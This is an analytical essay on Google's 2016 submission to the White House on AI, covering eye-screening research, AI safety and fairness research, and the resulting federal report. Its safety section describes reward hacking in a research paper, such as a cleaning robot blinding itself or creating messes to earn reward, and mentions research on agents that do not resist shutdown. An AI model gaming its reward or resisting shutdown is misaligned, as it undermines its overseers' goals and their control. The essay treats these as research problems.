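# Google's 2016 Submission to the White House on the Future of Artificial Intelligence

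## What did the White House ask, and what did Google send back?

In July 2016 Google sent the US government a letter of about 1,800 words on artificial intelligence (AI). It was one of 161 answers to a public call for views from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The Obama administration, then in its last year, was preparing a report on AI, which came out that October. Google's submission is an early public statement by a leading AI developer of what it thought the technology was good for, which of its problems deserved work, and what government should do about AI.

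### The request

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. The office's director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their science policy. On 3 May 2016, Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on AI (Fortune, 2016). The Council also set up a subcommittee on AI and machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having programmers write them. Felten said AI posed policy challenges "from jobs and the economy to safety and regulatory questions" (quoted in R&D World's *Artificial intelligence goes to Washington*).

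The four workshops became five, which ran from 24 May to 7 July in Seattle, Washington DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person, according to the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the 2016 report).

On 27 June, after three of the workshops had taken place, OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the RFI) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A request for information is a weaker instrument than a rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments on it before the rule binds anyone. OSTP proposed no rule, and answering was voluntary. It said only that the workshops and the subcommittee's work might feed into a public report.

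OSTP listed eleven topics:

1. the legal and governance implications of AI
2. its use for public good
3. safety and control
4. social and economic implications
5. the most pressing fundamental research questions
6. the research gaps that most needed filling
7. scientific and technical training, including how universities could keep their faculty while student numbers exploded
8. steps to encourage multidisciplinary research
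9. specific data sets that could speed up development
10. "market shaping" tools such as incentive prizes
11. anything else OSTP ought to consider

Respondents could skip topics, but OSTP asked them to number the ones they answered. It would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words. Respondents had less than four weeks, until 22 July, to reply.

On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses, which came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the 2016 report, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was the subcommittee's executive secretary and the contact for the RFI. Google's letter therefore went more or less directly to the report's drafters.

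### The letter

OSTP published the submission as Respondent 145, under the name Andrew Kim of Google Inc. The responses around it vary a good deal. Respondent 144 recommended modelling AI on the neural networks of the human heart and gut, and IBM, Respondent 146, sent little more than a link to an essay on its website.

The other two signers of Google's letter were Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist, and Sarah Holland, a manager for public policy and government relations. Corrado was a machine-learning researcher, and the Partnership on AI's *Greg S. Corrado* lists the TensorFlow software library and the search component RankBrain among his projects. The letter reflects both signers' roles, moving from products and research in the first half to policy requests in the second.

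Google's submission has a short opening and three parts. "Where We Are" describes the technology and its uses. "Three Near-Term Challenges for Machine Learning" names the priorities: preserving the field's open research norms, focusing research on tangible problems (safety among them), and diversifying the community that works on machine learning. "The Government as a Catalyst for Development" contains Google's requests to the government, from research funding to flexible regulation.

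Google focused on machine learning rather than AI as a whole. It set robotics aside as a separate field that people often lump in with AI, and added that its points "could be extrapolated to artificial intelligence more broadly". The focus was reasonable, because machine learning was the part of AI that had recently started to work well and the part that Google was selling. It also narrowed the subject. Google described AI as "not a speculative science-fiction technology but a practical software engineering tool", and the natural questions about such a tool concern its uses and defects.

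Google did not number its answers, so a reader has to work out which topic each passage addresses. It left out some of what OSTP asked about, including prizes and other market-shaping tools, and how universities could keep their faculty. The largest omission is AI's effect on work. Felten had put jobs first in his list of challenges, and the fourth topic covered social and economic implications, but Google did not mention job losses, wages or retraining. The closest it came was to express hope that the benefits will be "broadly shared throughout society".

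Google also did not mention weapons, though this omission means less because OSTP had not listed them. Nor did it discuss what the 2016 report calls General AI, a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It came closest when it complained that many discussions of machine learning were "speculative and focused on potential long-term implications and theoretical edge cases". Google argued that research questions had to be dealt with before society would face such hypothetical ones. None of these omissions broke OSTP's rules, and the letter was already within perhaps 200 words of the limit. Still, Google named four of its own computer science education programmes in its 1,800 words but did not discuss employment.

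### The case for public benefit

Google argued for machine learning mostly with examples from its own products. Google Translate, which learns from patterns in bilingual text, was handling more than 100 billion words a day in 103 languages. Google Photos let people search their pictures for "hugs" or "border collies" without labelling them first. Machine learning had improved spam and malware filters and voice recognition, and was helping to reduce the environmental impact of Google's data centres. Google credited much of the underlying science to government-funded basic research in the 1980s and 1990s. That research had become practical only once computing power, data and trained people were available.

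These examples are uneven evidence. The Translate figures measure use, which is a fair sign that people found the service worth having but doesn't show how good the translations were. The letter gives no figures for spam or data centres. All the examples describe a company improving what it already sold, rather than addressing the "pressing global challenges" in health, environment and transportation that Google expected the technology to help with next.

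One of Google's examples can now be checked. Google wrote that in research "to be published soon" it had shown how machine learning could make the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy "more broadly accessible". Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, so most guidelines recommend yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, often by photograph. Many countries have too few specialists to read the photographs.

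### The retinopathy study

The research appeared in the medical journal JAMA on 29 November 2016, four months after the letter. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) used 128,175 retinal photographs taken in the United States and India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. The team then trained a neural network, a mathematical function with 22 million adjustable numbers, without specifying what a haemorrhage or any other lesion looks like. For each photograph, the training procedure compared the network's grade with the doctors' grade and changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole collection many times.

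For each new photograph, the network estimates the probability of "referable" disease, which means retinopathy of at least moderate severity or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). Someone must then choose the cut-off above which a patient is sent to a specialist. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of referable cases that the system flags, but reduces specificity, the share of all other cases that it correctly does not flag.

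The team tested two cut-offs on two new collections of photographs, 9,963 from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. They treated the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer. With the stricter cut-off, sensitivity was 90.3% on the American photographs and 87.0% on the French ones, and specificity was about 98% on both. With the looser cut-off, meant for screening, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and 96.1%, while specificity fell to 93.4% and 93.9%. If 80 of 1,000 American photographs showed referable disease, the looser cut-off would catch 78 of them and raise about 60 false alarms.

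Google already had these strong results when it wrote to OSTP, since the team had run the tests in January and February. But the results measured accuracy, and Google's claim in the letter was about access. The study used stored photographs and didn't change any patient's care. Gulshan and colleagues wrote that further research was needed to determine whether using the algorithm in clinics was feasible and would improve outcomes.

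The paper also reports that the eight ophthalmologists agreed unanimously on only 19.6% of the referable American cases, so the "correct answer" was itself rather uncertain. The figures above exclude photographs that were not fully gradable, 1,158 of 9,946 in the American set. When the team put those back and counted an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral, specificity at the screening setting dropped to 84.0%.

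### In the clinics

In practice, the main problem was unreadable photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Patients there could wait up to ten weeks for a result, and the software was designed to give one in ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. But lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and the system rejected some photographs because they were blurred or dark. The original protocol automatically referred every patient whose photograph was rejected. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed this so that eye specialists first looked at the photograph and the patient's records, which spared some people an unnecessary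 trip and a day off work. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

Regulators were not set up to catch this sort of problem. As the 2020 magazine article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* pointed out, approval standards in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patient outcomes.

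The system stayed accurate when the photographs were good enough. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes its live use at nine Thai primary care sites. The largest body of evidence comes from India. Aravind Eye Hospitals, which had supplied photographs for the 2016 study, joined with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018 to use the system for screening. By early 2025 the system, now called ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues drew a random sample of 4,537 of these patients from 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists regrade the photographs. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) describes a trial in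 a mobile service for First Nations patients in Australia's Pilbara region.

| Evaluation | Setting | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues | Stored US photographs, screening cut-off | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues | Nine Thai primary care sites | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Brant and colleagues | 45 Indian sites | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |
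| ReachMD | Mobile service, Australia | Referable | 100% | about 95% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because "sight-threatening" disease starts at a more severe stage than "referable" disease. The Indian figures probably overstate the system's accuracy a little, since the researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders could reach a consensus. Even so, every patient in the sample with severe disease and a readable photograph got a referral, which is the result that matters most to patients. ARDA graded four of the severe cases as only moderate, but a moderate grade also triggers a referral.

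ARDA still rejected 20.9% of the Indian photographs as ungradable, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, ARDA rejected nearly a third. Each rejection sent a patient to a specialist. It is also unclear how much specialist time the system saved elsewhere. Ophthalmologists examined every patient at the hospitals in the study anyway, and they reviewed cases at the smaller vision centres by video or similar links. Only the diabetes clinics gave patients a photograph and a computer grade without a full eye examination.

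In October 2024, Google moved from running the programme with research partners to licensing the model (HIT Consultant, 2024). The licensees are Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* gave their joint aim as six million screenings over ten years, free to patients, once local regulators approve. That would require about 600,000 screenings a year, roughly the total the system had completed by then. Google and Perceptra later set a target of one million people for Thailand.

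## What did Google say about AI safety, and what research stood behind it?

Google discussed safety in the second of its three near-term challenges, in a passage of just over 300 words headed "Focus Research on Tangible Problems". It was concerned about the safety of using machine learning "in a variety of different contexts", which it did not specify. It also worried that systems trained on biased data may produce discriminatory results, though it thought they might also reduce discrimination by relying on "more objective criteria". Google conceded that "errors will emerge" and expected technical advances to help deal with them.

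Google's answer to both worries was "rigorous engineering research" that would give developers better tools. On safety, it cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published a month earlier. On discrimination, it praised the work of Moritz Hardt, one of its own researchers, and cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software used by courts. Google concluded from the investigation that developers needed better tools for diagnosing failures and that governments should release complete, high-quality data sets, particularly where public bodies use such systems. It also warned against expecting a "one size fits all" solution.

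Treating accidents and discrimination together makes sense in part, because both can happen without anyone intending harm, even when a system scores well on the measure its builders chose. But everyone agrees that something went wrong when a robot breaks a vase, so engineers can work on preventing it. With discrimination, people may disagree about what the right result would have been, and better engineering can't settle that disagreement.

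### The cleaning robot

Three of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, one of the company's research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Greg Corrado, who signed Google's letter, had given detailed feedback on the paper.

Amodei and colleagues write about accidents, which they define as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge" from poorly designed AI systems. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The designer writes the objective, which is the rule that computes the reward. To show what can go wrong, Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an office.

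"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by cause. In negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer has specified the wrong objective, so even perfect learning would lead to harm. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that the designer can judge correctly but can't practically check often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is correct, and the harm comes from the learning process or from training data that don't match the world.

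Negative side effects are damage that the objective ignores. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that is in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains many other things the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change in general. The simplest version penalises any difference from the room's starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

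Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer never intended. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Often the designer has picked a measure that tracks the real goal only under ordinary conditions. For example, because good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, a designer might reward the robot for using bleach, and the robot might then pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. By 2016, agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. In an older experiment, an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC.

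Scalable oversight is the problem of training an AI system when people have too little time to check its work thoroughly. Ideally, the robot would learn to satisfy a user who had spent several hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot must learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, even though it can seldom ask whose things they are. Amodei and colleagues propose training agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of attempts. As a first test, they suggest revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time.

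Safe exploration is also a problem because an agent that learns by trial and error has to do things whose results it can't foresee. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers could often avoid such disasters by hard-coding exceptions. A robot helicopter, for example, might override its learned behaviour and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. More general approaches include learning about dangers in simulation and letting the agent experiment freely only where it can recover from its mistakes.

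Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A robot that learned to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. The system may also be highly confident in its errors. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognisers that learned from clean recordings and failed on noisy ones. A good system would often do well in unfamiliar conditions, and would detect when it was doing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. Google's eye-screening software arguably acted cautiously in Thailand when it rejected dark photographs, but detecting the problem did not fully solve it, because the burden fell on patients who then had to see a specialist.

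The paper proposes research on the five problems but reports no solution to any of them. Amodei and colleagues call many of their ideas preliminary, and they write that "fully solving this problem seems very difficult" when discussing reward hacking. Most of their suggested experiments take place in toy environments or video games. Google cited the paper fairly, as an example of an approach. Google hoped that technical advances would "expand our ability to meet these challenges", but the paper also describes how progress could make them harder. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and thought that greater autonomy would make harm harder for people to correct.

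Their scheme was still in use in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* used the cleaning robot to explain accidents. But it added that Hendrycks and colleagues had by 2022 extended "safety" to cover monitoring and effects on wider systems.

### The court risk score

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a separate problem, along with privacy and security, so Google needed other sources for its claims about discrimination. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, from May 2016, examined COMPAS, which the company Northpointe made to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. The scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Judges in some states saw the scores at sentencing, and Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

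ProPublica obtained the Broward scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, with any score of 5 or more out of 10 treated as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
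| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share rated higher risk among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share rated low risk among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share rearrested among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

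Northpointe rejected the analysis and later released a paper arguing that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica accepted the figure behind that argument: about 60% of the people COMPAS put in the higher-risk group went on to commit new crimes, whether they were black or white.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they divided by different totals. ProPublica took the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had scored high, while Northpointe took the people who had scored high and asked how many reoffended. In ProPublica's counts, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested. If a score catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its high ratings are correct in each, it will give more high ratings, including more wrong ones, in the group with more reoffenders. That group also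 has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them must be wrongly rated high.

Google told OSTP that ProPublica's investigation illustrated how "partial or biased data" lead machine learning algorithms to draw incorrect inferences, but ProPublica had not shown that bad data caused the disparity it found. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so outsiders couldn't see what was driving the disparity, and the difference in rearrest rates would produce some disparity even with perfect records. Biased data may have played a part, since rearrests depend on what the police do as well as what defendants do. But the complete, high-quality data sets that Google wanted governments to release would not have ended the dispute.

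### Equality of opportunity

Hardt's own proposal appeared in October 2016, three months after the letter, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper first explains that deleting race from the data isn't enough, because other facts about a person can stand in for it. COMPAS had the same difficulty. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes a score less accurate.

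Hardt and colleagues also reject demographic parity, under which a lender would have to approve the same share of applicants from every group. They ask instead that qualified people have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Y = 1 means the applicant would repay the loan, Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves it, and A is the applicant's group.

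Suppose that 100 Blues and 100 Greens apply for loans, and that 80 of the Blues and 50 of the Greens would repay. The lender uses one cut-off score for everybody. It approves 72 of the 80 reliable Blues (90%) but only 30 of the 50 reliable Greens (60%), perhaps because it has little past data on Greens and predicts their behaviour poorly. To provide equal opportunity, it could lower the cut-off for Greens until it approves 45 of the reliable ones (90%). It would then also approve more Greens who will default, say 15 instead of 5, and would bear that loss. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the burden of poor predictions shifts from reliable Greens to the lender, which gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions.

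If the lender also approves 4 Blues who default, it approves 76 Blues in all. Demographic parity would then require it to approve 76 Greens, of whom at least 26 would default. Under equal opportunity it approves 60 Greens, but this outcome fails Northpointe's kind of test, because 95% of the approved Blues repay and only 75% of the approved Greens do. Hardt and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that such conflicts between fairness criteria arise in general.

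COMPAS fails the equal opportunity test. By ProPublica's counts, 77% of white defendants who were not rearrested had a low-risk score, compared with 55% of black defendants who were not rearrested.

Hardt and colleagues themselves also proved a limit on tests that use only the statistics for groups, scores and outcomes. They constructed a case in which two different scores produce exactly the same statistics. One score marks people up or down for the language they speak at home, which reveals their group but gives no further information about whether they will repay. The other is based on wealth, which directly affects repayment and also differs between the groups. Most people would find the language score more objectionable, but telling the two apart requires knowing, or assuming, how the numbers came about.

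In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research site, Hardt (2016) called the work "by no means the final word". But the work did give builders what Google had promised in its letter, a tool to measure and correct one kind of unfairness. A court or a lender still has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and Google did not discuss in its letter who should make that choice.

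### Was the near-term focus right?

Google's complaint that many discussions were "speculative" closely resembles one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They preferred to study practical problems in existing methods. Google's letter left out that they also expected those problems to matter more as AI advanced, and believed their approach would help with long-term as well as short-term risks.

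The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, recommended the same paper in its answer to OSTP. MIRI's reason was that the problems in the paper apply to near-future systems and probably to far more capable ones too. It quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, who said that when an objective covers only some of the things people care about, a system that optimises it will often push the rest to extreme values. The vase example shows the same problem, but a more powerful system could do much more damage. MIRI also wanted work that Google did not mention, such as designing agents that people can shut down and that have no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

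The Future of Life Institute, which works to improve humanity's long-term prospects, sent two versions of its answer. In both, it cited Amodei and colleagues and asked that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety and related work, such as making systems interpretable. It explained its reasoning more fully in the version published as Respondent 149. There it argued that safety matters in the short term for AI as it does for any widely used technology, but becomes more important as systems grow more powerful and general. If AI came to exceed most or all human mental abilities, the institute wrote, safety would become a question "of existential importance". Both institutes also warned that developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety, a risk that Google, a likely participant in such a race, did not mention.

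There is still a good case for Google's framing. In 2016, researchers could test an idea about side effects on a simulated robot and find out whether it worked, but they could not do this with a superintelligent agent. Henry Lieberman of MIT told OSTP that warnings of runaway AI were overblown because they assume great progress in building AI and none in controlling it. He still favoured safety research of the kind done for cars and aircraft. James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, argued that policy should respond to actual or likely harms and not to "hypotheticals or remote risks". His main concern was government use, as in criminal sentencing, where no competitor can profit by correcting a biased system. That fits the COMPAS case well. Even MIRI admitted that it is difficult to say much with confidence about AI's long-term impact, and it advised against broad regulation.

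Google and the two institutes therefore had similar views on what to research first. Google's mistake was to treat the long-term questions as a separate subject that could wait. If reward hacking is the same problem in a video game and in a much more capable system, the future risk is a reason to start early and to spend more than present-day accidents would justify. The 5% request follows from that reasoning, even if the exact figure is debatable. Google also asked for research funding but named no share for safety. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the White House's 2016 report "very promising" because it recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and the challenges they might bring.

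## What did Google ask of government, and what did the White House report say?

Google's letter ends with requests on research (including funding), government expertise, diplomacy, education and regulation. An earlier passage asks for better public data sets. The National Science and Technology Council addressed most of these subjects in the 23 recommendations of its 2016 report.

### The requests

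Google asked the government to keep funding long-term basic research, including work on the "potential limits and shortfalls" of machine learning. The Council agreed, giving the usual economic argument that companies do too little basic research because everyone benefits from it but only the funder pays. It put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. It also cited estimates that American spending on research of all kinds was a quarter to a half of the best level for growth. Neither Google nor the Council named a funding target for AI research.

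Google proposed task forces to try machine learning on problems in energy, transportation, the environment, urban planning and public health. It also wanted the government to make permanent programmes such as the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into federal agencies. The Council said some agencies needed help because they had little money for research. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, while the Department of Labor had $14 million, which limited its ability to test things like AI tutors for workers without degrees.

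The diplomatic requests were more closely tied to Google's business. Developers often train models on copies of many texts or images, which copyright may cover. American law has a broad exception called fair use, but some other countries allow less. Google wrote that machine learning depended on "flexible, well-designed limitations and exceptions" to copyright. It wanted the government officers who handle digital trade and the digital economy abroad to take on machine learning too. It also suggested that the G-20 group of large economies work on broad norms for research and development.

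On education, Google backed Computer Science for All, President Obama's initiative to teach the subject from kindergarten through high school. It argued that people with varied backgrounds would help identify problems with the technology. That is plausible, but the Council found little research so far on how a lack of diversity affects AI design. The lack itself was easy to document, since women made up 18% of computer science graduates, down from 37% in 1984.

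Finally, Google wanted a "cautious and nuanced regulatory approach" and preferred that "expert agencies take the lead on regulation of specific uses". Under this approach, the road safety agency would oversee a self-driving car and the medical regulator would oversee eye-screening software, even if both ran on similar neural networks. The argument for this is that the harm an error causes depends on how the system is used. Mislabelling a holiday photograph matters much less than failing to detect a pedestrian, and an agency that knows about roads can better judge how safe a car has to be.

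Privacy applies across sectors, so Google asked the existing agencies to keep "a harmonized approach" and to fit any new rules into their existing ones. It expected "consensus-driven best practices and self-regulatory bodies" to provide much of the remaining oversight. A self-regulatory body is an organisation through which an industry sets and applies rules for its own members. Google did not explain who would join these bodies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

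| Google's request | The 2016 report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term basic research | Makes it a federal priority (Recommendation 13) | Agreement |
| Task forces on social problems | Suggests partnerships with AI researchers and new high-risk research agencies (1, 3) | Partial agreement |
| Technical staff in government | Wants experts at senior level and staff exchanges (5, 6) | Agreement |
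| Flexible copyright exceptions | No recommendation | Silence |
| Wider role for digital trade officers | Wants an international strategy but doesn't mention the officers (20) | Partial agreement |
| Research norms through the G-20 | Wants more international exchange on research; lists other forums, such as the G-7 and OECD (21) | Partial agreement |
| Computer science education and diversity | Backs Computer Science for All and a study of the AI workforce (14) | Agreement |
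| Complete, high-quality data sets | Suggests an "Open Data for AI" initiative (2) | Agreement |
| Expert agencies regulate specific uses | Starts from existing rules and adapts them (5, 9) | Agreement |
| Harmonised privacy rules | No recommendation | Silence |
| Best practices and self-regulatory bodies | Supports voluntary, industry-led standards and a profession of AI safety engineering (19) | Partial agreement |

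### Two kinds of flexibility

Google had little reason to object to the Council's advice on regulation. The Council wanted policymakers to first ask whether existing regulations already covered a risk, and to adapt them if they didn't. Where a rule would raise costs or slow a useful product, officials should look for a less burdensome way to get the same safety.

But the Council's main examples show a more restrictive kind of flexibility than the one Google described. In August 2016, a Federal Aviation Administration rule allowed widespread commercial use of small drones. The drones had to weigh under 55 pounds and fly by day, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely. Google's letter instead favors letting innovative uses "flourish" and having agencies add rules to the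 extent that they prove necessary.

Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so an automated car must handle a great many rare situations correctly before anyone can call it equally safe. Airlines share data on incidents and near misses, but the car industry had no comparable system. The Council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry to share more data (Recommendation 7). Google's letter had asked governments to release data sets but did not offer any driving data, although the company was testing self-driving cars at the time.

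Columbus Research, a small company in San Diego, pointed out to OSTP that sector-by-sector regulation also has a gap. It imagined a well-meaning researcher who experiments with TensorFlow, Google's own software library, on rented cloud computers and accidentally releases a program that takes down networks. "Who would know?" it asked. No transport or medical agency would have been watching, because the accident happens before the software has any specific use. The company's possible remedies included monitoring internet traffic, having cloud providers watch for such activity, and registering some kinds of AI developer with the government. The Council did not recommend registration.

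### What the Council wanted from industry

In Recommendation 12, the Council asked industry to keep the government informed about the general progress of AI, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". Google had not offered to do this, but it had made a related promise to preserve the field's habit of publishing results and sharing code, which was one of its three priorities. From publications, however, the government learns only what a company has already done and chosen to reveal. The Council noted that competition might push commercial laboratories towards secrecy, which would make progress harder to monitor.

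The milestones were meant to give warning of General AI, and researchers at the workshops suggested several. One was a single system that could handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housework as well as a person. Another was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. The most commonly cited technical challenge was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish would quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

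The Council was also stricter than Google about safety. It reprinted the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" almost in full and described progress on them as slow. It said a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless practitioners can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. Google had written only that errors would emerge and that better technology would help. However, the Council didn't propose a general test of safety or anyone to enforce this standard, so outside regulated sectors it remained advice.

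On discrimination, the Council made a point missing from Google's letter, using an example from Moritz Hardt, the Google researcher whose work the company had praised. Suppose a website trains a model to detect false names. The model may learn that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. That rule is useful on average, but it will wrongly flag people from a small ethnic group with distinctive names. This will happen even if the data represent the population perfectly, because the group is small, so the better data sets that Google wanted would not fix the problem.

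The Council's other example was a photo-captioning system that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", though it was accurate on a high percentage of all photographs. The Council did not name the system, but it was Google Photos, which Google had recommended to OSTP for its ability to find border collies. The Council concluded that developers should test specifically for unacceptable errors and have people check some of the results. It also wanted federal agencies to verify that systems used for important decisions about individuals were effective and fair (Recommendation 16), and to review the terms of grants that pay for such systems in states and cities (Recommendation 17). Google had not asked for any such conditions on buyers.

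### "Little impact on current policy"

Google had set aside long-term questions as hypothetical. The Council discussed them but reached a similar practical position. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, it judged that concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

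If that is right, people can decide what to do without first agreeing on when General AI will arrive. The argument is a good one for choosing research problems, since people who worried about superintelligence and people who didn't were recommending the same paper. It is a weaker guide to how much to spend, because a government that thought the danger real would presumably put more money into safety and watch the leading laboratories more closely, even if it funded the same projects.

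The forecasts behind the judgement were also less settled than the Council's conclusion suggests. In its covering letter, the Council called broadly human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. Yet the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave General AI at least an even chance by 2040, 24 years away. The Council called such predictions highly uncertain, which seems a reason to hold the 20-year claim less firmly too.

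### Did Google influence the report?

The 2016 report contains much that Google wanted, but many of the other responses asked for similar things. The Council wrote that the "general consensus" among commenters was that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at ...". Its footnote cites Felten and Lyons, the officials who had announced the release of the responses, but does not cite any individual respondent.

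The respondents who favoured restraint did so for quite different reasons:

- Thierer and Castillo (2016), of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, defended "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. They opposed pre-emptive rules and proposals for a federal AI agency, because regulators can't predict which problems will appear.
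- Facebook asked for a "light-touch" approach that looks at outcomes for consumers and not at the underlying technology.
- The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, wanted regulators to "stand down for the time being".
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association thought the existing expert agencies could handle most harms and, like Google, wanted best practices and self-regulation.
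- MIRI based its advice against broad regulation on experts' uncertainty and on the good that AI could do in the near term. It still wanted incentives for developers to cooperate.

Microsoft proposed shared principles and continued public discussion, which it hoped would lead to "more meaningful regulations". It neither opposed broad rules nor asked for a light touch. It also suggested research into staged testing for AI in safety-critical fields, similar to clinical trials of drugs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, went a little further and asked the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

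So the Council's "general consensus" seems a fair summary of these responses, and the Council could have reached its position on regulation without reading Google's letter. But not all the responses were independent of Google, which belonged to two trade groups that responded, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Internet Association. The first used the same words as Google in asking for robust data sets "that enable responsible analysis and use", and the second described robotics in nearly the same terms as Google did. We can't tell from the overlap who wrote the phrases first, but anyone counting letters would have counted some of Google's views more than once.

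Google's more distinctive requests are a better test of its influence, because agreement on those would be harder to explain as coincidence. The Council made no recommendation on copyright, did not take up the proposal for digital trade officers, and left the G-20 off its list of international forums. Several of the requests it did meet were for things the administration was already doing, such as Computer Science for All, which was the president's own initiative.

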